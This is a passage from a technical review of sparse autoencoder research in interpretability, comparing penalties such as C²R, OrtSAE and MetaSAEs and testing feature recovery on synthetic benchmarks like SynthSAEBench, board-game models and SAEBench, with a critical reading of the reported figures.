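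The best result came from a hard limit on the number of active neurons, which also limits joint firing. If a tenth of the neurons can be active, only about 1% of all pairs can fire together on one input. In the unmodified model, about 85% of neurons were active, so about 72% of pairs fired together. But with this limit, about 35% of neurons never fired on the validation data. SAEs trained on the remaining activity used fewer latents but reconstructed that activity less accurately, so the features may still have been entangled.

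The author also inspected 20 neurons from each model by hand. Nine were clearly monosemantic in the model with the hard limit, five in the baseline, and four in the model with the correlation penalty. The difference between four and five could easily be chance, so the evidence that decorrelation does harm comes from the automatic measure. The author calls the results preliminary.

### Whether monosemantic neurons hurt performance

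All of these methods assume that monosemantic neurons are worth having. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) propose instead that monosemantic neurons hold back performance in large models and that training should inhibit them. They report supporting experiments on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, found no consistent link between monosemanticity and model size. They estimated monosemanticity from each neuron's bias and the length of its input weights. In the Pythia family, the estimate was higher for the 410-million-parameter model than for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but lower for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They caution that models of different sizes may differ in their data and training.

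To show that monosemanticity helps, Yan and colleagues added a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a toxicity test judged by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B scored 44 with ordinary preference training and 56 with the penalty. Llama 3 8B's score rose only from 56 to 57. The benefit also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty.

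The penalty, however, compares the activations that different inputs produce, not those of different neurons. Rotating the neurons doesn't change these comparisons, so the penalty is the same for monosemantic neurons as for neurons mixed by a 45° rotation. The improvement shows that making the activations for different inputs more distinct can help preference training, but it is weak evidence about monosemanticity. Yan and colleagues did find a larger spread in activation across neurons in the deeper layers, which they treat as a sign of sparser activity.

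*SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) also compares inputs, here the words within a text. A small network learns which words matter for classifying the text, and the loss penalizes overlap between the activation vectors of those words and others. SAFR is unusual in also allowing for related words, through another term that rewards overlap between words that the model's attention links strongly.

Chang and colleagues tested SAFR on one-layer transformers that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed a capacity score for each word from the dot products between words, much as Scherlis and colleagues had done for features. They then deleted the 30% of words with the highest capacity:

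| Data and model | Accuracy on full text | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary transformer | 70.2% | 66.2% |
| SST-2, SAFR | 73.0% | 55.8% |
| IMDB, ordinary transformer | 80.1% | 76.6% |
| IMDB, SAFR | 78.5% | 50.0% |

With SAFR, capacity was a much better guide to which words the classifier needed. Deleting words at random lowered accuracy by only two to three percentage points. But the test doesn't show that any neuron represents a single feature. Like Yan and colleagues' penalty, the overlap penalty doesn't change when the neurons are rotated. Very strong penalties reduced the classifier's accuracy on SST-2 to 63%.

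### An encoder without a decoder

In an SAE, accurate reconstruction gives latents a reason to represent different things. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, removes the decoder and uses explicit penalties instead. The encoder turns each input into distances d_j from learned patterns, where a smaller distance means a better match. Training minimizes

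L = −log Σ_j exp(−d_j) − Σ_j log Var(d_j) + Σ_{i≠j} corr(d_i, d_j)²

The first term requires at least one unit to match each input. The second keeps units from producing the same output for every input, and the third keeps them from duplicating one another.

Oursland trained 64 units on images of handwritten digits and added the terms one at a time. With only the first term, all 64 units stopped responding to differences between inputs. The variance term kept them responsive but left them highly redundant. Their squared correlations added up to 1,875 across 4,032 ordered pairs, so the typical correlation was about 0.68. The decorrelation term reduced the sum to 29, for a typical correlation of about 0.08. Because the penalty directly minimizes this sum, the reduction confirms that the penalty works but is not independent evidence of better features.

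A more independent test used the units' outputs to classify the digits. A linear classifier was 93.4% accurate on these outputs, compared with 90.3% for an SAE with an L1 penalty and about 92% for the raw pixels. But reconstructing the inputs from the decoder-free encoder's outputs gave a much larger error, 0.143 against the SAE's 0.026. Oursland reused the encoder weights for this reconstruction instead of training a decoder.

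The units learned templates of whole digits, which help to classify digits but don't separate the features that occur together in an image. The encoder also has far fewer units (64) than input dimensions (784 pixels). In an overcomplete encoder, the units' linear readings could not all be uncorrelated, because the lower bound on total overlap also applies to correlations. Only the activation function could reduce the correlations below that bound. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the method can separate features in superposition.

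### C²R and activity across a batch

C²R (cross-sample consistency regularization) adds a penalty to ordinary SAEs, which Jin and colleagues describe as penalizing the co-activation of latents with similar directions. A penalty that did exactly this, multiplying overlap by joint firing, would be zero for both dictionaries in the animal example, because the true latents don't overlap and the latents under full absorption don't fire together.

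The actual C²R loss is different. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and computes

ρ² (|Z_i| + |Z_j|)

where ρ is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative, and |Z_i| is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch. The loss is the average over all latents. It never multiplies two latents' activations, so for given directions and strengths it makes no difference whether they fire on the same inputs.

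This still discourages absorption, because strengthening a latent that is already active on many inputs adds little to its |Z|. Suppose a batch of 100 inputs contains 25 animals, including five dogs, and all decoder columns have length 1. If the "animal" latent fires on the dogs too, its |Z| rises from √20 to √25, or by 0.53. If the "dog" latent absorbs the animal part instead, its |Z| rises from √5 to √10, or by 0.93. An L1 penalty encourages absorption, because absorption adds only 2.07 to the total activity, while firing the "animal" latent on the dogs adds 5.

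The sum |Z_i| + |Z_j| by itself does not remove absorption completely. Jin and colleagues show that it grows with further absorption only once the share of the general feature that has moved exceeds

1 / (1 + √(A/B))

A is the general feature's total squared activation on inputs without the specific feature, and B is the total squared activation of the specific feature's own part. In the animal and dog example, A is 20 and B is 5, so the sum is lowest when a third of the "animal" activation on dogs has moved. The factor ρ² corrects this in this example because it is zero only when nothing has moved. In trained SAEs, the median A/B was about 82, which puts the threshold at about 10%, and 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs tested were above their thresholds.

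### What C²R achieved

Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 100 latents active. To find out which parts of the penalty matter, they also applied it to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, and removed the weighting by similarity. The output score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when it runs on the reconstructed activations, from 0 (as bad as zeroed activations) to 1 (unchanged).

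| SAE | Output score | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.960 | 0.332 | 0.199 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.105 | 0.061 |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.059 |
| C²R on all pairs | 0.944 | 0.566 | 0.026 |
| C²R without similarity weighting | 0.844 | 0.433 | 0.052 |

The dictionary with the lowest absorption had directions that overlapped much more than those of the ordinary SAE, so low absorption alone does not show that a dictionary is good.

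In five repeated runs, absorption averaged 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.082 for OrtSAE, 0.066 for C²R and 0.036 for Matryoshka SAEs. The 95% intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so C²R's advantage over a plain orthogonality penalty is uncertain on this model. The gap was larger in a single comparison on Llama-3-8B, where OrtSAE had 0.098 and C²R had 0.041. C²R also made it easier to remove misleading cues from a classifier, scoring 0.105 compared with 0.035 for BatchTopK and 0.117 for Matryoshka SAEs.

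Since |Z| depends on how often a latent fires, the penalty may have little effect on rare features. Jin and colleagues looked for higher absorption among rare first letters and found none, but they tested an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so the result doesn't show whether C²R works equally well for rare and common features. They also acknowledge that C²R might suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

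C²R is therefore the best evidence so far that a penalty based partly on activity can reduce absorption while only slightly worsening reconstruction. But its loss doesn't measure joint firing, so its success isn't evidence against the argument that a true joint-firing penalty would make absorption worse.

### MetaSAEs

A penalty on directions can also change which latents fire together. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the meta-SAE of earlier work from a test into a part of training. The main SAE's loss includes a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild:

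exp(−|D_i − D̂_i|² / σ²)

Here D̂_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction D_i, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction error grows. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the new directions.

Levinson trained a main SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large and a meta-SAE with 1,800. He measured co-occurrence as the average absolute φ coefficient over all pairs of latents, where φ is the correlation between two latents' on-off firing. The best setting lowered co-occurrence by 7.5% but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. The strongest penalties raised both, co-occurrence by 2.6% to 3.8% and reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. Levinson suggests that these penalties forced directions apart even where the overlap reflected real structure in the data.

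The 7.5% reduction may overstate the benefit. It is the drop from 0.00227, for one ordinary SAE, to an average of about 0.00210. Four other ordinary SAEs, trained independently, averaged about 0.00215 with very little variation. Compared with those four, the reduction is only about 2%, unless Levinson measured them differently.

Levinson also tested how well a language model's description of a latent helps a judge tell real examples from altered ones. With the penalty, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is guessing, and 51.6% of latents scored higher than their closest counterparts in the ordinary SAE.

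In one case, the ordinary SAE had a single latent for the word "too", while the penalized SAE had one for "too" meaning "excessively" and another for "too" meaning "also". The split makes sense to a reader, but the descriptions of the new latents were less useful for predicting when they fire. They scored 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original latent.

On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting improved the description scores by 8.6%, but the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. Levinson treats these results as tentative because the SAEs had not finished training.

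Even a clear drop in co-occurrence would not show that the latents had moved closer to the true features, because absorption can also reduce it. In the animal example, absorption lowers φ from 0.40 to −0.11, so its absolute value also falls. Levinson did not measure absorption, so some of the reduction could come from general latents that no longer fire when they should.

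## Which methods recover features that are known in advance

Low overlap, low absorption and accurate reconstruction are only indirect signs that a dictionary is right. A direct test compares the dictionary with the true features, which nobody knows for a language model. Researchers therefore also test SAEs on synthetic activations. They choose the feature directions W, draw sparse feature values f, compute h = Wf, and train an SAE on h alone. They can then compare the SAE's directions with W and the firing of its latents with f.

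### Scoring recovery

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) | For each true feature, take the cosine similarity of the closest learned direction, then average over the features |
| Matched mean correlation (MCC) | Pair latents and features one to one in the best possible way, then average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs |
| Uniqueness | Find the closest feature to each latent, count the different features found, and divide by the number of latents |
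| Precision | Of the inputs on which a latent fires, the share that contain its feature |
| Recall | Of the inputs that contain the feature, the share on which the latent fires |

F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. MCC compares directions and, despite its name, does not measure correlated firing.

Suppose three features are perpendicular, and an SAE learns one latent halfway between the first two and two copies of the third. The MMCS is 0.80, because the mixed latent is the best match for both of the first two features, with a similarity of 0.71 to each. The MCC is only 0.57, because one of those features has to pair with the extra copy of the third, at a similarity of 0. Uniqueness is 0.67.

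A latent can score higher on direction than on firing, or the reverse. In the earlier absorption example, the "animal except dog" latent has exactly the right direction but fires on only four fifths of animals, so its F1 is 0.89. The "dog and animal" latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true "dog" direction.

### The first recovery experiment

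In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tested whether a simple L1 autoencoder could recover known features. They represented 512 features as random directions in 256 dimensions and made about five active on each sample, at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some pairs tended to occur together. *Explaining Taking features out of superposition*, a reader's guide, gives the number of samples as about 15 million.

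With 512 latents, the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly for penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3. Weaker penalties gave low reconstruction error but poor recovery. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features also worked, though MMCS fell slowly as they grew. The researchers were slightly surprised, because they had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using directions mostly unrelated to the true ones.

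Larger dictionaries also seemed to need larger penalty weights, at least partly because the researchers divided the penalty by the number of latents. One of them later called this a mistake. With that division, a dictionary eight times as large needs eight times the weight to penalize each latent as strongly.

MMCS also excludes latents that are not the closest match for any feature. An oversized dictionary can therefore score well even if it contains many wrong or duplicate directions, and an analyst who doesn't know the true features can't tell which ones to discard.

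Other researchers soon reproduced the toy result, and in 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues applied the method to language models. The original team had been less successful with real activations. They trained SAEs on a six-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and looked for the signs that had indicated the right dictionary size on the toy data. One sign was dead latents, which almost never appeared in the toy data until the dictionary had more latents than there were features. On the transformer, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, which suggested more than 100,000 features. Another sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which was low on the transformer.

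The same researcher later regretted publishing the 100,000 figure and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained long enough. The agreement test may also be unreliable. According to the reader's guide, agreement in the toy data looked highest for a dictionary with half as many latents as features. The guide suggests that small dictionaries learn the most common features, which larger ones also contain, so a dictionary that is too small can still agree with a larger one.

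For *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey and colleagues used toy data with eight times as many features as dimensions, and a tiny language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream. The results from the toy data and the language model now looked much more alike. However, the researchers labelled six of 31 randomly sampled latents from the language model as clearly or possibly polysemantic.

### A harder synthetic test

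Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much more demanding dataset:

| | 2022 experiment | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 512 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 768 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 21 |
| Average number active | 5 | 34 |
| Latents | 512 in the main test | 4,096 |
| Hierarchy | none | 128 trees |

Each tree starts with one general feature, and each feature branches into four more specific ones, down through three levels. The trees together contain 10,880 features. A specific feature can fire only if its parent does, its strength scales with the parent's, and no two siblings fire together. The most common feature has a base firing rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

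The feature directions are random, except that a short optimization pushes them apart. A feature's absolute cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A random dictionary would also have an MCC of roughly 0.15, so that is the baseline for comparing methods.

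The data are far outside the earlier worst-case guarantee for unique sparse codes. The largest overlap in the dataset must be at least 0.15, so the guarantee covers at most three active features. Even the best possible arrangement of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions would raise that limit only to 14. But most combinations of features are much easier to separate than the worst one. A typical overlap is about 0.036, and overlaps differ in sign, so interference from 33 other features of equal strength typically adds up to about a fifth of the true signal.

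To check that the features were detectable, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labelled examples to train a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common ones. The probes had a mean precision of 0.980, recall of 0.968 and F1 of 0.974. Each probe computes one dot product and applies a threshold, much as an ordinary SAE latent does. The usual encoder can therefore detect these features accurately if training finds the right weights.

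### How the five designs did

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random seeds per setting. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, well below the probes' 0.974. Chanin's *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) reports their best MCC as 0.78. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored similarly, between the Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on both recovery and reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored badly on MCC and F1. A researcher who chose a design by explained variance would have picked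 one of the worst at finding features, a danger Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had described in *Sparse but Wrong*.

The SAE's F1 of 0.88 is an average over its latents, each compared with its closest feature. Features without a latent don't lower it, so it doesn't measure the share of features that the SAE found. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own.

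Allowing more latents to fire raised recall and lowered precision. The best L0 also depends on which score is used. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 35 SAEs on the same data. Their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 and stayed high at large L0, but F1 fell for most designs once L0 passed an optimum. Someone who wants accurate directions for changing a model's behaviour might therefore choose a larger L0 than someone who wants accurate detectors.

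The ranking was stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the firing rates or the depth of the trees. Stronger correlations slightly raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents mix correlated features. The main exception was that the standard L1 SAE had the best MCC when the strength of a feature's firing varied a lot. Under this condition, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design, because weak firings are hard to tell from interference.

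The benchmark may especially favour Matryoshka SAEs. Their innermost dictionary had 128 latents, exactly enough for the roots of the 128 trees, which are the 128 most common features in the data. The test with deeper trees also used 128 roots, so it doesn't show how much the advantage depends on this match.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse features

Matching Pursuit did not learn more accurate directions than the usual encoder, even though it corrects for interference in a way that the usual encoder can't. In the small simulation by O'Neill and colleagues, more powerful encoders did learn more accurate directions. To find out why Matching Pursuit didn't, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, keeping the 16,384 features and an L0 of 25.

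As the space became narrower and overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the Matching Pursuit SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. This is easier in a narrow space, because any 25 independent directions span about a tenth of a 256-dimensional space but less than 2% of a 1,536-dimensional one. Matching Pursuit can also select its 25 from thousands to fit whatever part of the input is not yet reconstructed.

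Correcting the encoder's estimate a little may still help. Chanin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments on the benchmark in a loop, and occasionally made suggestions. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes was an encoder that first estimates the latent values and then corrects them once using the reconstruction error, as in ISTA. A single correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well.

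Most of the other changes were simpler. Training started with a larger L0 and gradually lowered it, gave slightly more weight to badly reconstructed inputs, and sorted the latents by how often they fired before dividing them into nested levels. It also stopped most of the larger reconstructions from adjusting the latents of the smaller dictionaries. In a comment on the post, another researcher reports an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, also found by AI agents, that switches off any active latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction.

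All these improvements came from repeated attempts to raise the score on one dataset, and Chanin suspects that some work only on that dataset. On language models, the correction step seemed to fail at the strength that had worked best on the synthetic data. At lower strengths, any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise.

### What a narrow dictionary can show

An SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 features, so hedging limits its score even on the features it does represent. A perfect encoder would not prevent this. Even if a lone "animal" latent fires at exactly the right strength, the best decoder column is the average activation vector for an animal, a + 0.2d, which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true direction, a.

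Chanin measured this effect on the benchmark by giving a decoder with 4,096 columns the exact feature values and training it to minimize reconstruction error. Its MCC was only about 0.87, while a dictionary containing the true directions would score 1. Part of the gap between 0.78 and 1 therefore comes from using squared error with too few latents. Any design trained this way would face roughly the same limit.

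Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow width because they expect SAEs on language models always to have fewer latents than the model has features, and they see recovery under that constraint as the problem to solve. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a design would find every feature if it had enough latents, which matters to someone who wants a complete list. Korznikov and colleagues ran a synthetic test with equal numbers of latents and features and also found incomplete recovery in most cases. Shi and colleagues caution that the percentages from that test are not comparable with MCC, because the data and the matching rules differ.

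The features in SynthSAEBench are also linear directions by construction, which matches the assumption behind SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there, since nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate.

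### Good matches that never fire

A high cosine similarity between a latent and a feature does not show whether the latent fires when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested both similarity and firing in toy networks, starting with the networks themselves.

Bal first trained the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 features. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so superposition has no benefit. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle. Features can therefore appear to be in superposition because training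 stopped too early. This risk is greatest for sparse features, where researchers most expect real superposition.

The capacity score can also mislead in the other direction, by being low for features that the network represents. With 160 features, each absent from 99% of inputs, each had a capacity of only about 0.08, below the 0.1 that Bal had used as a first sign that the network ignores a feature. But their directions had an average squared length of 1.40, so the network clearly represented them. Most of them were bound to score low because the total capacity of a 20-dimensional layer is at most 20, or 0.125 per feature on average.

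Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on a network that had compressed 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it:

| SAE | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
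| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Within each design, the SAEs with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. Only 1.6 features were active per input on average, so even the best setting allowed more latents than necessary. The worst result is no better than chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match about 11% of the features at the 0.9 threshold. With around four active latents, TopK clearly beat L1. Bal also confirmed that L1 had shrunk the latents' values. Readjusting these values while keeping the same latents active raised them by 22.5% on average in the L1 SAE and barely changed them in the TopK SAE.

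The next test presented each feature alone and recorded whether its closest latent fired. In the TopK SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 features had an almost perfectly aligned latent that never fired for them. The network had stored each of these two features opposite another feature on the same axis, and one latent was the closest match for both features in the pair. That latent always fired for one feature, but its input was negative for the other, so the ReLU set it to zero. Both features still counted as recovered because the score used absolute cosine similarity, which treats opposite directions as identical.

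Keeping the sign, or pairing latents and features one to one, would have revealed these cases. Another latent may have represented the second feature. Bal tested only the closest match, so a latent with slightly lower similarity and the correct sign could have fired without being counted.

Setting one of the silent latents to a negative value still raised the output for its second feature 310 times as much as the average change in the other outputs. An analyst could therefore use such a latent to insert that feature, but a monitor that relied on the latent firing would never detect the feature.

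Bal's claim that up to 77% of recovered features in a poor SAE were causally inert is misleading. The figure comes from a first run with k = 13, in which the closest latents to 17 of the 22 features never fired. Most of those latents were not close enough to count as recovered, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 that was. In a second run with stricter control of randomness, 18 of the 22 features counted as recovered, and three of those had latents that never fired. Recovery at the same setting rose from about 11% to 82% between the two runs, so the exact rates from any one run are unreliable. The problem with opposite pairs is more certain, because it follows from the geometry and appeared in both SAEs of the second run.

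Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Bal estimated each concept's direction from eight sentences about the concept and eight others. Only seven of the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with a latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. The poor matches may reflect bad estimates as much as missing features.

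### Board games

Models that play board games are a compromise between synthetic data and language models. Training shapes their activations, as in a language model, but researchers can work out the state of the board from the moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only to predict legal Othello moves from earlier moves. The model was not given the board or the rules, but a probe could read the position of the discs from its activations.

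In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on such an Othello model and on a chess model that had learned from 16 million human games. They used two scores. Coverage measures how well single latents detect each property of the board, such as a knight on a particular square. Board reconstruction combines latents. It first selects those that almost always indicate a property correctly, with a precision of at least 0.95, and then predicts the property in new games whenever any of them fires. Shi and colleagues report the best results for chess:

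| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs found information that the model had learned. The difference between their two scores suggests that many latents respond to a board property only in certain situations, so it takes several to cover all the cases. Splitting or absorption would produce this pattern, but the model may also have separate features for those situations. The probes show only that a property can be read from the activations, not which units the model uses.

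Researchers can also use the board to detect scores that are high for the wrong reason. In the first layer of the chess model, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs still reached a board reconstruction score of 0.52. The score fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares, whose positions are easy to guess. They also found that SAEs with 8,192 latents matched the board better than those with 4,096, although the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not distinguish the two sizes.

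Other board-game results suggest that L1 is not the best way to enforce sparsity. An early study found only nine of 180 board-state features in an Othello model. *Alternative sparsity methods* reused that study's code and reported that several replacements for the L1 penalty, including a variant of TopK, did significantly better. Matryoshka SAEs were the best design on SynthSAEBench but had no clear advantage on board games in tests by Bussmann and colleagues.

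The rankings may differ because board positions are much less sparse than text. Most of a board's 64 squares can matter at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines an Othello model with a 128-dimensional residual stream. In the later feedforward layers, close to 128 latents were active on average, though the paper says its SAE training was probably not optimal. With that many active latents, sparsity does little to favour the true directions over others. Poor recovery on a board game is therefore weak evidence that the same SAE method would fail on language.

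### Penalties that still need a recovery test

Tests with known features now cover the L1 penalty, JumpReLU's penalty on the number of active latents, hard limits on that number such as TopK, and the nested losses of Matryoshka SAEs. None of the five designs in SynthSAEBench penalizes overlap between directions or joint firing. The main evidence for OrtSAE, C²R and MetaSAEs comes from language models.

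SynthSAEBench would favour an orthogonality penalty, because its optimization step applies almost the same penalty to the true directions, and even a parent feature and its child have nearly perpendicular directions. The penalty could still separate an SAE's directions too far. The 4,096 most common true directions have an average nearest-neighbour overlap of about 0.14, so an SAE that pushed its own directions much further apart would have to move them away from the true ones. A harder test would give related features overlapping directions, as Zhang and colleagues did in their hierarchical data, and check whether the penalty wrongly removes that overlap.

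The dataset also has the mix of independent and hierarchical features needed to test a joint-firing penalty. If such a penalty makes absorption worse, it should lower the recall of the latents for parent features. Training one SAE on the benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100.

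## What tests on trained language models show

On a trained language model, researchers can only test for properties that a dictionary of separate features should have, such as accurate reconstruction, easily described latents, and edits that change only one thing. A dictionary of wrong directions can also have some of these properties, so a score means little unless it is compared with such a dictionary's score.

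### The tests in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight tests into what is now the standard suite. Six of them look for general signs of a good dictionary:

| Test | What researchers do | What separate features should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Run the model on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations | Little change in the model's predictions |
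| Automatic description | Have a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict where the latent fires | Accurate predictions |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a labelled concept on only the k most relevant latents | High accuracy, even with one latent |
| Cue removal | Train a classifier on data where profession and gender always match, then switch off the latents for gender | A classifier that relies on profession alone |
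| Targeted perturbation | Switch off the latents for one class, such as one profession | Damage to the classifier for that class only |
| Fact editing | Replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" | A model that places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French |

The other two tests measure absorption on first letters and try to remove a model's knowledge of biology without harming its other knowledge.

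Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and the best design depended on the test. BatchTopK gave the best reconstructions when fewer than 100 latents were active. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less well but led on five of the eight tests at the usual levels of sparsity. SAEs with an L1 penalty did badly on most tests but had the best single-latent probing scores when more than 200 latents were active.

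Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and latents that were easier to describe. But absorption worsened in every design (only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs), and cue removal worsened in most, as one would expect if wide dictionaries split and absorb features. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in cue removal on Gemma-2-2B but not on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

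### How much of a score is noise

Many new designs claim improvements of a few hundredths on these tests. To find out how much scores vary by chance, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
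|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic description | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Fact editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Cue removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These figures leave out the variation from retraining the SAE, which can be larger. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times, a different SAE scored best in each round of training on several tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench partly because tests on language models were too noisy to distinguish between designs.

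A more serious problem with cue removal and targeted perturbation is that they can give better SAEs lower scores. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. On synthetic data, a dictionary of the exact true features scored lower on cue removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. OrtSAE's gain of 0.014 over BatchTopK on cue removal in Gemma is therefore very weak evidence that its features are better.

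Sparse probing did better. On synthetic data, its scores rose with the accuracy of the learned directions. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the quality of their directions varied considerably. The test is therefore better for identifying bad dictionaries than for ranking good ones.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* questions the assumption that an SAE with few active latents can reconstruct activations well only if it has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 of them active on each input. They matched the SAEs' size and sparsity to the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

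In one setting, all features were equally common. In the other, their firing rates ranged from about three in a million to 6%.

| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs in the bottom row still explained 67% to 73% of the variance. With equal firing rates, only three of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With unequal rates, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. Recovering these can be enough for a good reconstruction, since the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings.

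This test is hard because it has only 100 dimensions, and finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes on the order of 100 by the rough rule from compressed sensing, k log(d/k). Interference is typically about half as strong as the feature being read, compared with a fifth in SynthSAEBench. The data still contained enough information to find the directions, since TopK succeeded when features fired at equal rates. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

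TopK's advantage may not be general. Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again recovered features best and Matryoshka SAEs did worst. Matryoshka SAEs did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on the same dataset, which did not include TopK. The two studies score recovery differently, but the order of Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs also reversed between them, so the details of training may matter as much as the design.

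### Dictionaries held near random directions

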